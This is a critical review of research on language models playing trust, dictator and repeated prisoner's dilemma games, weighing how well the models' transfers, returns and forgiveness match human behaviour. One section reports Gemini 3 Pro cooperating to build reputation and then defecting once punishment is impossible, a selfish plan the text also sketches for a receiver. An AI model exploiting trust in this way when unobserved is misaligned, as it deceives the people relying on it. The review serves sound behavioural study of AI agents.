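Xie and colleagues had language models play versions of all these games. They tested GPT-4, four older OpenAI models, and three sizes each of Llama 2 and Vicuna, whose weights anyone could download. All these models are now several generations old. They set the temperature to 1, higher than in most of the studies described so far, because they wanted varied answers.

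The 53 personas included a software engineer in New York and a police officer in Los Angeles, and the sample prompts include instructions to forget being an AI and simulate a human being. Xie and colleagues required the model to write out its beliefs, desires and intentions before naming an amount, because a positive transfer could be a random number. They count a transfer as trust only if it is positive, is no more than $10 and makes sense given the stated reasoning.

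GPT-4's answers mostly met this standard. As one persona, the model wrote of a strong belief in the goodness of humanity and sent all $10. As another, an analyst, it wrote that it had no information about the other player and sent $5. This is decent evidence that the amounts were not random, but weaker evidence about motive, because a model that has just written warmly about humanity is likely to follow with a large number, whatever led it to write that way.

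The six games were the trust game, the tripled dictator game, Bohnet and Zeckhauser's trust game and their matching game in which chance decides the outcome, Fetchenhauer and Dunning's choice between a person and a gamble (counted as one game with two prompts), and a repeated trust game. The human figures below come from Cox and from Fetchenhauer and Dunning.

| | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sent in the trust game | $6.0 | $6.9 |
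| Sent in the dictator game | $3.6 | $6.3 |
| Difference | $2.4 | $0.6 |
| Difference as a share of the trust-game transfer | 40% | 9% |
| Trusted a person at 46 per cent odds | 54% | 72% |
| Took a gamble at the same odds | 29% | 21% |

Xie and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that GPT-4 expects a return as people do, because it too sent more when the receiver could send money back. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.05, one-tailed). Their appendix gives a lower p-value, 0.03, for Llama-2-13b, but their main text says that model showed no such tendency, perhaps because it sent less when the receiver could send money back.

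The size of the effect, however, suggests that GPT-4 was mostly being generous and would have sent nearly as much to someone who could give nothing back. About 40 per cent of what people sent depended on the chance of a return, compared with about 9 per cent of what GPT-4 sent. The amounts sent by people and GPT-4 differed by 90 cents in the trust game and by $2.70 in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot return anything.

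Two features of the prompts complicate the comparison. The dictator prompt omits the clause about returning money but does not say that the other player cannot return any. A model that recognised the familiar set-up might have responded as if returns were possible, in which case the 9 per cent is too low. The prompts also do not mention the receiver having any money at the start, whereas Cox's receivers had $10. A player who dislikes inequality would find giving more appealing when the receiver has nothing.

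That second difference cannot explain much of the gap. A dictator who wanted to finish with the same amount as a recipient who started with nothing would send $2.50, leaving each with $7.50. GPT-4 sent $6.30 on average, which leaves the dictator with $3.70 and the recipient with $18.90. The recipients in Ashraf et al. also started with nothing beyond a small fee for turning up, yet people gave them only 24 per cent of the endowment, compared with GPT-4's 63 per cent.

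In Bohnet and Zeckhauser's two games, Xie and colleagues stated the odds, from 0.1 to 1.0, and counted how many personas took the risk at each level. They did this instead of asking for a minimum probability because they found that models had trouble with that concept. More of GPT-4's personas took the risk as the odds improved, and its curve was the closest to the human one. Two older OpenAI models also responded to the odds, but smaller models such as Vicuna-13b often did not.

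This shows that GPT-4 responded to the risk. Bohnet and Zeckhauser designed the pair of games to test whether players demand better odds when a person decides the outcome than when chance does. Xie and colleagues do not discuss whether GPT-4 did so, and their prompts would have made it hard to tell. Bohnet and Zeckhauser labelled the options neutrally, but in the chance version, Xie and colleagues asked whether the model would "trust the other player" just after explaining that the other player makes no decisions.

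The choice between a person and a gamble produced the largest contrast. GPT-4's personas trusted the person 72 per cent of the time and took the gamble 21 per cent of the time, a gap of 51 percentage points, about twice the human gap of 25. Xie and colleagues take this as evidence of a human-like preference for relying on people. But their gamble pays only the player who takes it, while trusting the person also gives that person $10 or $20. The coin-flip experiment suggests that this difference hardly matters to humans. That may not hold for a model that gives away $6.30 when it has nothing to gain, and Xie and colleagues did not run a gamble that also paid a second player. The wording may have contributed too, since the gamble prompt uses the phrase "trust the bet", and a character that GPT-4 has written as kind and sensible might well trust people and distrust bets.

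### Why Xie and colleagues saw alignment

Xie and colleagues judge what they call behavioural alignment by whether the same factors affect models and people, and whether play develops in the same way over time. Their case is reasonable by that standard. GPT-4's behaviour changed in the same direction as people's: it sent more when a return was possible, took more risks when the odds improved, and preferred trusting a person to taking a gamble.

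They also compared 16 pairs of GPT-4 agents with 16 human pairs in the repeated game. They looked for three patterns: returns usually larger than transfers, a fairly stable return share, and no frequent swings in the amounts. The patterns appeared in 87.5, 87.5 and 100 per cent of GPT-4 pairs, but in only 62.5, 56.25 and 43.75 per cent of pairs using GPT-3.5, an older model. The patterns separate the two models well, but they are an undemanding test of resemblance to people, because a sender who always sent $5 and a receiver who always returned $7 would show all three.

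The other evidence is the stated reasoning, which changed between the games much more than the amounts sent did. In the trust game, one persona wrote about putting faith in people, and in the dictator game the emphasis moved to fairness and kindness.

The conclusion that GPT-4's trust is highly aligned with human trust is therefore correct about the direction of the effects but not their size. Size matters for the simulations Xie and colleagues have in mind. If a researcher used GPT-4 personas to predict how transfers would change if receivers could no longer repay, the predicted fall would be about 9 per cent, while Cox's figures imply a fall of about 40 per cent.

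Xie and colleagues also tested how changing details of the trust game affected the amount sent. When the prompt gave the partner's gender, GPT-4 sent women $0.55 more than its usual amount and men $0.21 less. This $0.76 gap was slightly larger than the $0.60 gap between what GPT-4 sent in the trust game and in the dictator game, where the partner cannot return any money.

Most models also sent less to an AI than to a human. Vicuna-33b, for example, sent $0.40 more than usual to a partner described as a real person and $0.84 less to one described as a language model. Xie and colleagues call this a preference for humans over agents. But the models were playing human personas, so the difference may instead reflect the model's prediction of how a human would treat a machine.

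Explicit instructions had uneven effects. GPT-4 was one of the few models that sent more when told "you need to trust the other player" and less when told "you must not trust the other player". Most models followed only the second instruction, which lowered the average transfer of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 by $1.26. Telling GPT-4 to think step by step raised its transfer by only two cents.

### Reading a high transfer

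On its own, a high transfer supports only the claim that, given this prompt, the agent will hand money to a stranger when it could keep it. That may matter if the agent will handle someone's savings, but it is not evidence that the agent expects its partner to be honest. Evidence of that would require the agent to send clearly more than it gives in a dictator game whose prompt says outright that nothing can come back. The evidence would be stronger if its transfers also rose and fell with the return it predicts, or with return rates that the researcher supplies. Claims about betrayal require a comparison with a version of the game in which chance determines the return and the payments to the second player are the same.

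Few studies of newer models have done as much. Guan and colleagues applied Cox's control to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, but their prompts gave different example amounts, which may explain some of the gap they found. *Social Priors* compares a person with a random device, which is closer to Bohnet and Zeckhauser's design.

Other researchers have varied the sender or the conversation without changing the game. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) compares senders given a selfish persona, an unselfish persona or no persona with senders given the detailed personas of Xie and colleagues. This comparison can show whether a model follows its assigned persona, but not why a model without one sends the amount it does. In the repeated game, only Claude without a persona began as human players do, by sending over 60 per cent.

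*Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* treats its 36 investment prompts as facets of one trust score, the amount invested divided by the budget, and does not separate trust from other motives for investing. When the stakes were high, DeepSeek invested less after attempts to build rapport, which the paper interprets as distrust. The same drop in the score could also occur if those attempts had made the model less generous or more cautious about risk.

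The same doubt applies to *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025), which describes a "collapse" of trust in newer GPT models. GPT-4 gave about 91 per cent as much in the dictator game as it sent in the trust game. If earlier GPT models sent money mainly out of generosity, a fall in the amount sent could mean that newer models are less generous but expect others to repay them as much as before. Running the dictator game on the same models would help to show whether trust or generosity fell.

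## What the amount returned measures

The receiver already has the money, so unlike the sender, it doesn't have to predict what the other player will do. In a one-shot game, it is also free to return nothing. The amount returned is therefore more direct evidence than the amount sent of whether people can rely on an agent that holds their money, although the agent may have more than one motive for returning it.

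### Trustworthiness, reciprocity and generosity

A receiver is trustworthy if the sender does not end up worse off for having sent the money. Because the amount sent is tripled, the receiver must return at least a third of what they receive, and the human average of 37 per cent is only just above that. Reciprocity concerns the reason for returning money. A reciprocal receiver gives back more because the sender chose to send more, whereas a generous receiver would give money to anyone in the sender's position, even someone who had sent nothing.

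Suppose both players start with $10 and the sender sends $6. The receiver now has $28 and the sender has $4. To find out why a receiver returns money, a researcher can create the same holdings without any act of trust. The experimenter gives one player $28 and another $4, and the richer player may give away up to $18. Three imaginary receivers might behave like this:

| Receiver | Gives in the control | Returns in the trust game | Sender's gain or loss |
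|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $0 | $8 | +$2 |
| Ben | $8 | $8 | +$2 |
| Cleo | $0 | $3 | −$3 |

Ana and Ben are equally trustworthy, but Ana is repaying a favour, while Ben gives to people who have less than he does. The trust game alone cannot distinguish these motives. Cleo is reciprocal but returns too little to be trustworthy.

These differences would matter if an agent handled its owner's money. An agent like Ana might keep money that reached it by mistake, since nobody had done it a favour. An agent like Ben would return that money, but might also give its owner's money to a stranger who had less.

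### The receiver's control game

Cox ran this control with 32 new pairs, each matched to a pair from the trust game. One player got the amount the original sender had kept, and the other got $10 plus the tripled transfer. Cox did not tell the players that other people's decisions had set these amounts, because players who knew might have wanted to pass on the original sender's kindness.

Receivers in the trust game returned $4.94 on average, while players in the control gave $2.06. By Cox's measure, the $2.88 difference is reciprocity, or 58 per cent of what receivers returned. Of the 13 receivers whose partners had sent all $10, five returned at least that much. Only one of the 13 matching players in the control gave that much. Receivers were still not trustworthy on average, because senders had sent $5.97 and so lost about a dollar.

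The statistical evidence for reciprocity was mixed. The difference between the two games was significant in one test (p = 0.018), just short of the usual threshold in a second (p = 0.061) and not significant in a third (p = 0.219).

Later studies have not settled the matter. Mayo and colleagues repeated the experiment online with $1 endowments. Receivers returned 63 cents in the trust game and 54 cents in the control, not a significant difference. Neither dropouts nor misunderstood instructions seemed to explain this result. Adjusting for how long people had waited and how quickly they decided gave weak evidence of reciprocity (p = 0.07). Samples of about 30 pairs could easily miss a modest effect, but Drucker and colleagues' replication of Cox also found no significant difference for receivers.

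However, Di Bartolomeo and Papa (2015), in *Trust and reciprocity*, report that Cox's design does reveal reciprocity once the analysis accounts for how unequal the players' holdings are when the receiver decides. People may well be reciprocal in one-shot games, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that senders give more when a return is possible.

### When the return share rises with the transfer

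A simpler test for reciprocity is whether receivers return a larger share when the sender has sent more. Ashraf et al. show why it can be a mistake to read this pattern as reciprocity, as many economists have.

Their sender starts with 100 units and their receiver with nothing, so after a transfer of s the two hold 100 − s and 3s. A receiver who only wants both players to finish with the same amount returns

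r = 2s − 50,

or nothing if s is below 25. This receiver returns nothing after a transfer of 25, a third of the tripled money after a transfer of 50, and half after a transfer of 100. The share rises steeply although the receiver feels no gratitude at all.

To see whether real receivers behaved this way, Ashraf et al. asked each one how much they would return for every possible transfer. The share they returned rose by about five percentage points for every 100 units received. But the rise almost disappeared when the analysis accounted for how each person would want to divide the money, judging by what they gave in an ordinary dictator game. People who gave away half their money in the dictator game returned a share about 15 percentage points larger than people who gave nothing.

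Ashraf et al. conclude that receivers return money mainly out of unconditional kindness and that reciprocity plays a smaller part. However, all the factors they measured together explained less than a quarter of the variation in returns, so most of what makes one receiver more trustworthy than another remains unknown.

Researchers can easily ask a language model how much it would return for every possible transfer. If the share it returns rises with the transfer, they still need the control game to tell whether the model is repaying trust or evening out the money.

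### Three early chatbots as receivers

*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) found that three chatbots resembled people in how they sent money but not in how they returned it. The chatbots were ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard (since renamed Gemini), as they were between November 2023 and January 2024. Their developers have replaced all of them several times, so the results are now of historical interest.

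Both players started with 12 points. The sender could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, which were tripled before they reached the receiver, and the receiver could return any of the points it then held. The chatbots played one-shot games, six-round games, and a version in which a die roll after each round could end the game early. Each chatbot played against itself, with 600 to 700 one-shot games for each persona and 330 to 500 of each longer game. The human data came from 82 women who had played the one-shot and six-round games in an earlier experiment on testosterone.

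In the one-shot game, people and chatbots without a persona all sent about half their points. Their returns differed:

| | Returned in the one-shot game | Returned in the first of six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| People | 17% | 34% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 32% | 51% |
| Bard | 27% | 17% |
| Claude | 23% | 21% |

These percentages include the receiver's own 12 points, so they are not return shares in the usual sense. After a transfer of 6 points, which is about the average, the receiver holds 30 points, and the sender breaks even if the receiver returns 20 per cent of them. By this rough calculation, people in the one-shot game returned slightly too little to count as trustworthy, while all three chatbots returned enough.

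Compared with the one-shot game, people returned twice the percentage when five more rounds were to follow, while Bard and Claude returned less. ChatGPT-4 returned so much that it would typically have ended the round with fewer points than the sender.

The chatbots also responded little to how much the sender trusted them. When a sender increased the transfer by 10 per cent of the endowment, human receivers returned about 3 percentage points more of their holdings. Claude returned 1 point more and Bard 0.3, and ChatGPT-4 showed no clear response. In the version with the die, ChatGPT-4 returned about 1 point more, and Bard returned less when the sender sent more.

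The human response is not clear evidence of reciprocity either, because a receiver who always equalised the two players' points would respond at close to the same rate. In this game, that receiver would return 33 per cent of its holdings after a transfer of 4 and 50 per cent after a transfer of 12, a rise of about 2.5 percentage points for each extra tenth of the endowment sent.

Instructions had a much larger effect. When told to play a selfish person in the one-shot game, Claude returned nothing, ChatGPT-4 returned 7 per cent and Bard 17 per cent. When told to play an unselfish person, they returned between 37 and 50 per cent. The study compared them with the women who had given least in a dictator game, who returned 18 per cent, and those who had given most, who returned 20 per cent. The chatbots seem to have exaggerated the difference between selfish and unselfish people. The small gap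 between the two groups of women is also hard to reconcile with the finding of Ashraf et al. that people who give more in the dictator game return more in the trust game.

All these returns are harder to interpret because the chatbot played 30 one-shot games, or five longer ones, in response to each request and chose the moves for both sides. It may have been writing a plausible set of results instead of deciding what to do with money that another player had entrusted to it.

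### Finding out what a model expects

Yan and colleagues collect a chain of predictions from a model, in which each prediction determines the examples the model is given next. The chain is meant to reveal the model's prior, meaning the return shares it would predict before being given any evidence.

A chain might start from a return share of 0.9. A program generates five earlier pairs in which the senders sent $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9, so the receivers got a total of $75 after tripling. The program returns each of those dollars with probability 0.9, which sends back about $67. It then shows the model the five results, and the model predicts what share the next receiver will return. If the model answers 0.8, the program replaces the old pairs with five new ones generated from a return share of 0.8 and prompts the model again. Yan and colleagues ran 270 chains of 30 rounds for each of 20 models,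 with 30 chains starting from each of nine values from 0.1 to 0.9.

The chain works because each answer is a compromise between the examples and what the model already expected. Suppose the model combines the two as probability theory recommends. If its prior has mean μ and the examples show a return share of x, its best estimate is

wμ + (1 − w)x,

where w is the weight of the prior. The examples change every round but the prior does not, so the answers drift towards μ and the starting value loses its influence. After t rounds, the expected distance from μ is (1 − w)ᵗ times what it was at the start.

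If the prior matched the human data that Yan and colleagues use (mean 0.372, standard deviation 0.114), w would be about 0.18. A chain that started at 0.9 would then reach an average of 0.80 after one round, 0.44 after ten and 0.38 after twenty. This fits their report that the chains typically settled within 20 rounds.

The method is less certain to recover the prior's spread than its mean. A chain reproduces the whole prior if each answer is a random draw from the model's updated beliefs. If the model instead gives its best estimate every time, which is how Yan and colleagues describe the task, the chain's answers centre on the right mean but vary too little. With the human figures above, their standard deviation would be about 0.08 instead of 0.114.

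Of the 20 models, GPT-4.1 came closest to the human distribution, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.130 (zero means two distributions are identical). Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B produced distributions with two peaks, consistent with predicting two types of receiver. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted lower returns than people give.

The human distribution comes from Johnson and Mislin's pooled studies, and its spread appears to show how much the average return differs between studies. Individual receivers vary far more. In Cox's trust game, nine of the 26 receivers who got any money returned nothing, which would be almost impossible under a distribution this narrow. GPT-4.1's prior therefore resembles the averages of human groups. A model that accurately predicted that a third of strangers would keep everything would be rated less human by this measure.

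GPT-4.1 is also the only model for which Yan and colleagues report how well the prior predicts its own returns as the receiver. They showed it one earlier pair, had it choose a return, and tried to predict that return by combining the pair with a prior. The elicited prior did slightly better than the human one, but this is weak evidence. Even a prior that treated every return share as equally likely gave predictions that correlated with GPT-4.1's choices at 0.79, compared with 0.82 for the elicited prior. Since that uniform prior adds almost no information, most of the correlation must come from GPT-4.1 following the example it had just seen.

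### How the description of the sender matters

In a second experiment, Yan and colleagues described the sender as a doctor, an AI or a public figure instead of using a neutral description. GPT-4.1's average predicted return ranged from 29.8 to 44.7 per cent. A statistical model fitted to its answers estimates a predicted return of 18 per cent for a sender described as neither warm nor competent. Competence alone raises this to 20 per cent, warmth alone to about 35 per cent, and both together to about 45 per cent.

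The same statistical model explained 81 per cent of the variation across the more realistic descriptions, using GPT-4.1's own ratings of each person's warmth and competence. GPT-4.1 rated Mahatma Gandhi 0.95 for warmth and Elon Musk 0.40, and rated both 0.90 or above for competence. From those ratings, the statistical model predicts that Gandhi would get back about 43 per cent and Musk about 30 per cent.

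The person described is the sender, so the figures concern how well others would repay that person. Yan and colleagues suggest that such differences may reflect whom people trust more, but a prediction that receivers would return 43 per cent to Gandhi does not show how much Gandhi would return to them.

### Expecting repayment and repaying

An honest receiver may expect most people to cheat, so GPT-5.2's low predictions are not evidence that it would keep the money itself.

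In people, trusting others and being trustworthy do seem to be linked. In the study by Ashraf et al., receivers who said in a questionnaire that they could trust strangers returned between five and nine percentage points more than those who said they could not. Oddly, senders who gave that answer did not send detectably more. People may judge strangers partly by what they would do themselves. If so, their answers partly reflect their own honesty. A language model is trained on text about many other people, so its predictions about them may be unrelated to its own conduct.

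Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, measured a model's expectations and choices separately, but only for the sender. They trained some copies of an open model, Qwen3-32B, on invented documents saying that people who use AI assistants mostly want to help others, and other copies on documents saying that these people mostly want to exploit others. They then gave every copy a record of an AI user repaying ten earlier senders well. Both groups predicted that they would get about $15 back if they sent the full $10, but the copies trained on helpful users sent $8.60 on average, while those trained on exploitative users sent $3.70.

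When the receiver was an unfamiliar person, copies of a second model, OLMo, that were trained on exploitative users expected slightly more back than the other copies ($13.20 against $12.60) but sent less ($1.10 against $3.40). A sender's choice ought to depend on the return it expects, but in these cases the expected return poorly predicted the amount sent. There is even less reason to infer what a receiver will do from its expectations, because a receiver can decide what to return without predicting anyone's behaviour.

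## Cooperation, retaliation and forgiveness over repeated rounds

A receiver who returns money in a one-shot game gets nothing for it. If the same two players meet for several rounds, returning money may earn the receiver more later, because the sender can reward a good return with another transfer. After a bad return, the sender can retaliate by sending nothing or forgive the receiver by sending money again, so researchers can observe both responses. Repetition also makes kindness harder to recognise, since a player may act generously to earn more in later rounds.

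Suppose a sender passes on $5, which is tripled to $15, in each of ten rounds, but stops for good if the receiver ever returns less than $6. An honest receiver returns $6 and keeps $9 each round, ending with $90. A receiver who keeps all $15 in the first round gets nothing afterwards. The best selfish plan is to return $6 for nine rounds and keep the full $15 in the tenth, for a total of $96. Nobody could tell a receiver following this plan from an honest one until the tenth round.

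Most research on how language models retaliate uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where every move is clearly either cooperation or defection. In a trust game, the researcher has to choose a cut-off for defection, such as a return share below one third.

### Two rates from one record

Here is an invented record of ten rounds, with C for cooperation and D for defection:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
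|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | C | C | C | D | D | C | C | C | C | D |
| Partner | C | C | D | D | C | C | C | D | C | C |

Researchers usually calculate how often the agent cooperates just after its partner has cooperated (the reciprocation rate) and just after its partner has defected (the forgiveness rate). The partner cooperated in rounds 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 and 9, and the agent cooperated in the next round five times out of six, a reciprocation rate of 83 per cent. The partner defected in rounds 3, 4 and 8, and the agent cooperated only after round 8, a forgiveness rate of 33 per cent. The partner's move in round 10 does not count, because no move follows it.

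Against this partner, tit-for-tat would have a reciprocation rate of 100 per cent and grim trigger 33 per cent. Both would have a forgiveness rate of zero, because both defect immediately after the partner defects. When the partner starts cooperating again, tit-for-tat resumes cooperating but grim trigger keeps defecting. In the record above, the agent resumes cooperating in round 6. Many people would call that forgiveness, but it counts as reciprocation in the usual statistics.

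Retaliation and forgiveness rates are becoming standard measures. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of social tests for AI agents, records both in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, along with whether the agent defects at the end.

### Why the last round matters

An agent that cooperates only to gain from later rounds should stop when it knows it is in the last one, but an agent that cooperates for other reasons need not.

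The agent in the invented record defects in round 10, as an investor would, although its partner has just cooperated. This lowers its reciprocation rate from five out of five to five out of six. If a model always defects at the end, its reciprocation rate will understate how responsive it was to its partner during the rest of the game.

### Affonso's comparison of 25 models

Affonso ran the largest of these comparisons, with 826,990 decisions. Most games lasted ten rounds. The prompt included the number of rounds and the full history, and used neutral letters for the moves. Sixteen mostly smaller models played each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies, with five trials of each combination. Nine larger models played only fixed strategies, once per combination. The 13 fixed strategies for the prisoner's dilemma included tit-for-tat, grim trigger, constant cooperation, constant defection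 and some that did the opposite of the model's last move.

The models scored fairly similarly in games of coordination and competition, but their cooperation scores ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso sometimes labels these figures prisoner's dilemma rates, but they are averages over ten games. These include four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games, in which players pay into a pot that grows and is shared equally, and a game about whether to visit a bar that may be crowded.

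The meaning of "cooperation" varies slightly across the ten. In the harshest prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector earns 7 points and the other player earns nothing, so two players who took turns exploiting each other would each average 3.5 points a round, more than the 3 they would each get if both always cooperated.

Affonso's trust index and cooperation rate come from separate games, with the trust index drawing on games that include the one-shot and repeated trust games. GPT-5 Nano scored lowest on both measures, but the two do not always match. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B cooperated only 20 per cent of the time, yet its trust index of 0.59 was slightly above the average for Anthropic's models. A low cooperation rate in games like the prisoner's dilemma therefore does not prove that a model would send little in a trust game.

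The table gives the main results for five models, in per cent:

| Model | Overall cooperation | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
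| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Affonso sorts models into three types by how they play near the end of the game. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperates through the last round, which Affonso thinks may mean that it values cooperation for its own sake. Gemini 3 Pro cooperates strategically and defects once nobody can punish it. GPT-5 Nano defects from the start. People typically cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the last round.

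### What last-round cooperation shows

Gemini 3 Pro gave the clearest result. It cooperated in about 33 of 61 games in round 9 and in none of them in round 10, so it must have been responding to the end of the game. Affonso compares this to a theory that the economist David Kreps and three colleagues published in 1982, in which a selfish player cooperates early to build a reputation and exploits it at the end. The Gemini 3 models' written reasoning fits that account, since they write about trust and reputation until round 9 and then about strategy and defection. But a model could make the same moves without any plan if it cooperated out of habit and noticed only in round 10 that the game was about to end.

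Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57 per cent of last rounds, almost the same rate as in round 9, so it apparently went on responding to its partner as if another round were coming. The 57 per cent does not measure how often the model was willing to cooperate, because some of its partners always defected, and even a perfect tit-for-tat player would have been well below 100 per cent by then. Nor does it show that the model cooperated whatever its partner did.

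This pattern doesn't hold for all of Anthropic's larger models, although Affonso's summary suggests it does. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was equally steady and Claude Opus 4.5 fell by about eight percentage points, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 61 to 32 per cent.

A model that plays the last round like any other may be kind, or it may have failed to use the fact that the game is ending, as Affonso acknowledges. The 32-billion-parameter model in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* did not cut back in a known last round either, but the paper suggests that backward induction may appear only in larger models, such as those Affonso tested. If so, Claude Opus 4.6 is less likely to have failed in this way, though this is an inference from other models.

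Affonso also had the models play a game in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a growing pot or pass. A player using backward induction, which means reasoning back from the end of the game, would take the larger share on the first turn. Results for each model in this game would help show whether the Claude models can reason this way, but Affonso reports them only as part of a broader score for strategic depth.

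The Claude models' written reasoning mentions fairness and mutual benefit in the last round. This is only weak evidence for Affonso's reading, because a model that writes about fairness throughout the game may simply keep doing so.

### Reciprocators and grudge-holders

Affonso also classifies the models by how often they cooperate after a partner cooperates and after a partner defects. "Strict reciprocators" cooperate more than 60 per cent of the time after cooperation and less than 10 per cent after defection. "Grudge-holders" also cooperate more than 60 per cent of the time after cooperation, but forgive defection less than 3 per cent of the time. GPT-5 Nano is an "unconditional defector". Llama 3.3 70B is an "anti-reciprocator", because it cooperated 14 per cent of the time after cooperation and 22 per cent after defection. Affonso pools ten games, so Llama's result could arise if it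 cooperated more in games where its partners defected more, even if defection didn't make it more likely to cooperate within any single game.

Affonso classes GPT-4.1 as a strict reciprocator, although its forgiveness rate of 1.5 per cent makes it a grudge-holder by these thresholds. He applies the grudge-holder label to Gemini 3 Pro, at 2.8 per cent, and two other Gemini 3 models. These percentages rest on small counts: GPT-4.1 cooperated after about 3 of 195 defections, Gemini 3 Pro after about 5 of 181 and Claude Opus 4.6 after about 8 of 179. Differences of two or three moves are too small to show that the models have different characters. The evidence is much better for the smaller models, which played far more games. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated after about 6 of 1,875 defections, and Claude Haiku 4.5 after about 120 of 2,370.

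The label "grudge-holder" is also misleading. Tit-for-tat never cooperates straight after a partner's defection, so it would count as a grudge-holder under Affonso's thresholds, even though Affonso likens grudge-holders to grim trigger and strict reciprocators to tit-for-tat. To tell whether a model holds a grudge, researchers have to check what it does after its partner returns to cooperating.

Gemini 3 Pro's reciprocation rate may understate how readily it cooperated, because the rate includes the last round, when it always defected. If its partners cooperated about as often in round 9 as in other rounds, excluding the last round would raise the rate from 78 to roughly 87 per cent. Before the last round, it probably responded to cooperation much as the Claude models did.

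### Small models, flagships and new generations

The widest gap in cooperation, which Affonso describes as 48-fold, is between Anthropic's flagship and one of OpenAI's smallest models. Among the nine larger models alone, cooperation ranged from 23.0 per cent for GPT-5.3 to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. This difference of about threefold is still large for models a company might choose between.

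One trial per combination is too few to show how a larger model usually plays against a particular partner. The averages are more reliable because each covers between 56 and 90 games. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's average is 64 to 79 per cent.

Small models are harder to compare with large ones because they had different partners. Claude Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in 72 per cent of the preceding rounds, while the partners of Claude Haiku 4.5, which also faced models such as GPT-5 Nano, had cooperated in half. Haiku cooperated about 37 per cent of the time after the first round. If its partners had been as cooperative as Opus's, and it had still cooperated as often after each kind of move, its rate would have been about 51 per cent. That would close a little under half of the gap between the two models. This estimate is rough because the partners were partly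 reacting to how each model treated them.

Affonso concludes that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size or generation does. But the evidence consists of averages and ranges for each developer, and the ranges overlap: 39 to 72 per cent for Anthropic, 2 to 54 for OpenAI and 8 to 57 for Google.

Changes between generations are easier to interpret when the models are of similar size. In OpenAI's "Mini" line, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 for GPT-5 Mini. In Google's "Flash" line, it rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8 for Gemini 3. Each model played hundreds of games under the same design, so chance is unlikely to explain these shifts.

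The larger models do not follow the same trends. OpenAI's fell from 53.7 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 23.0 for GPT-5.3, then rose to 48.4 for GPT-5.4. Google's fell from 56.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Affonso has no older generation of Anthropic models to compare, so the finding that the company's larger models held steady covers only versions 4.5 and 4.6.

Affonso warns that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that "defects 33 times more frequently", but this figure is wrong. GPT-5 Mini defects less than twice as often as GPT-4o Mini, about 94 per cent of the time compared with 50, and cooperates about an eighth as often. Thirty-three is roughly the ratio between the cooperation rates of GPT-4o Mini and the smaller GPT-5 Nano. The practical advice still holds, because a customer who had tested the old model would misjudge the new one.

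### Changing the chance of another round

A known last round gives only one chance to see whether an agent responds to the future. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros varied how likely the game was to continue. They entered language models and ten simple strategies in prisoner's dilemma tournaments, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each round the match ended with a probability that the prompt stated, and strategies that scored well got more copies in the next phase. The cooperation rates of two of the models were:

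| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least one half. Gemini cooperated in the two tournaments above that threshold and almost never in the third, so its cooperation looks strategic. GPT-4o mini cooperated most when it had the least to gain, and it was eliminated from that tournament by the third phase. It made only 194 decisions there, and the researchers ran each tournament only once, but the difference between the two models is so large that chance is an unlikely explanation.

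In one of the rare cases where Gemini cooperated despite the 75 per cent chance of the match ending after each round, it had miscalculated the average match length as four rounds instead of 1.33. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as a sign that the written reasoning affects the move, because cooperating would have been sensible if the average had been four rounds. The example supports their interpretation, but it is a single case.

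They also divide the usual two rates into four, according to what both players did in the previous round. This distinguishes an agent that cooperates after being exploited from one that cooperates after both players have defected. It also shows how often an agent returns to cooperating after exploiting its partner, which is something like an apology. In the invented record, the agent cooperated after one of the two rounds in which its partner exploited it and after the one round in which it exploited its partner, but not after the round in which both defected.

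In a final tournament made up mostly of language models, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated 63 per cent of the time after being exploited, GPT-4o mini 47 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9 per cent. After exploiting a partner, they returned to cooperation 65, 32 and 16 per cent of the time, respectively. GPT-4o mini had been less forgiving against the simple strategies, cooperating only 16 per cent of the time after being exploited, although the chance of the game ending was the same 10 per cent. Its forgiveness therefore varied with its partners, whereas Payne and Alloui-Cros describe these patterns as "strategic fingerprints", which suggests that they belong to the model.

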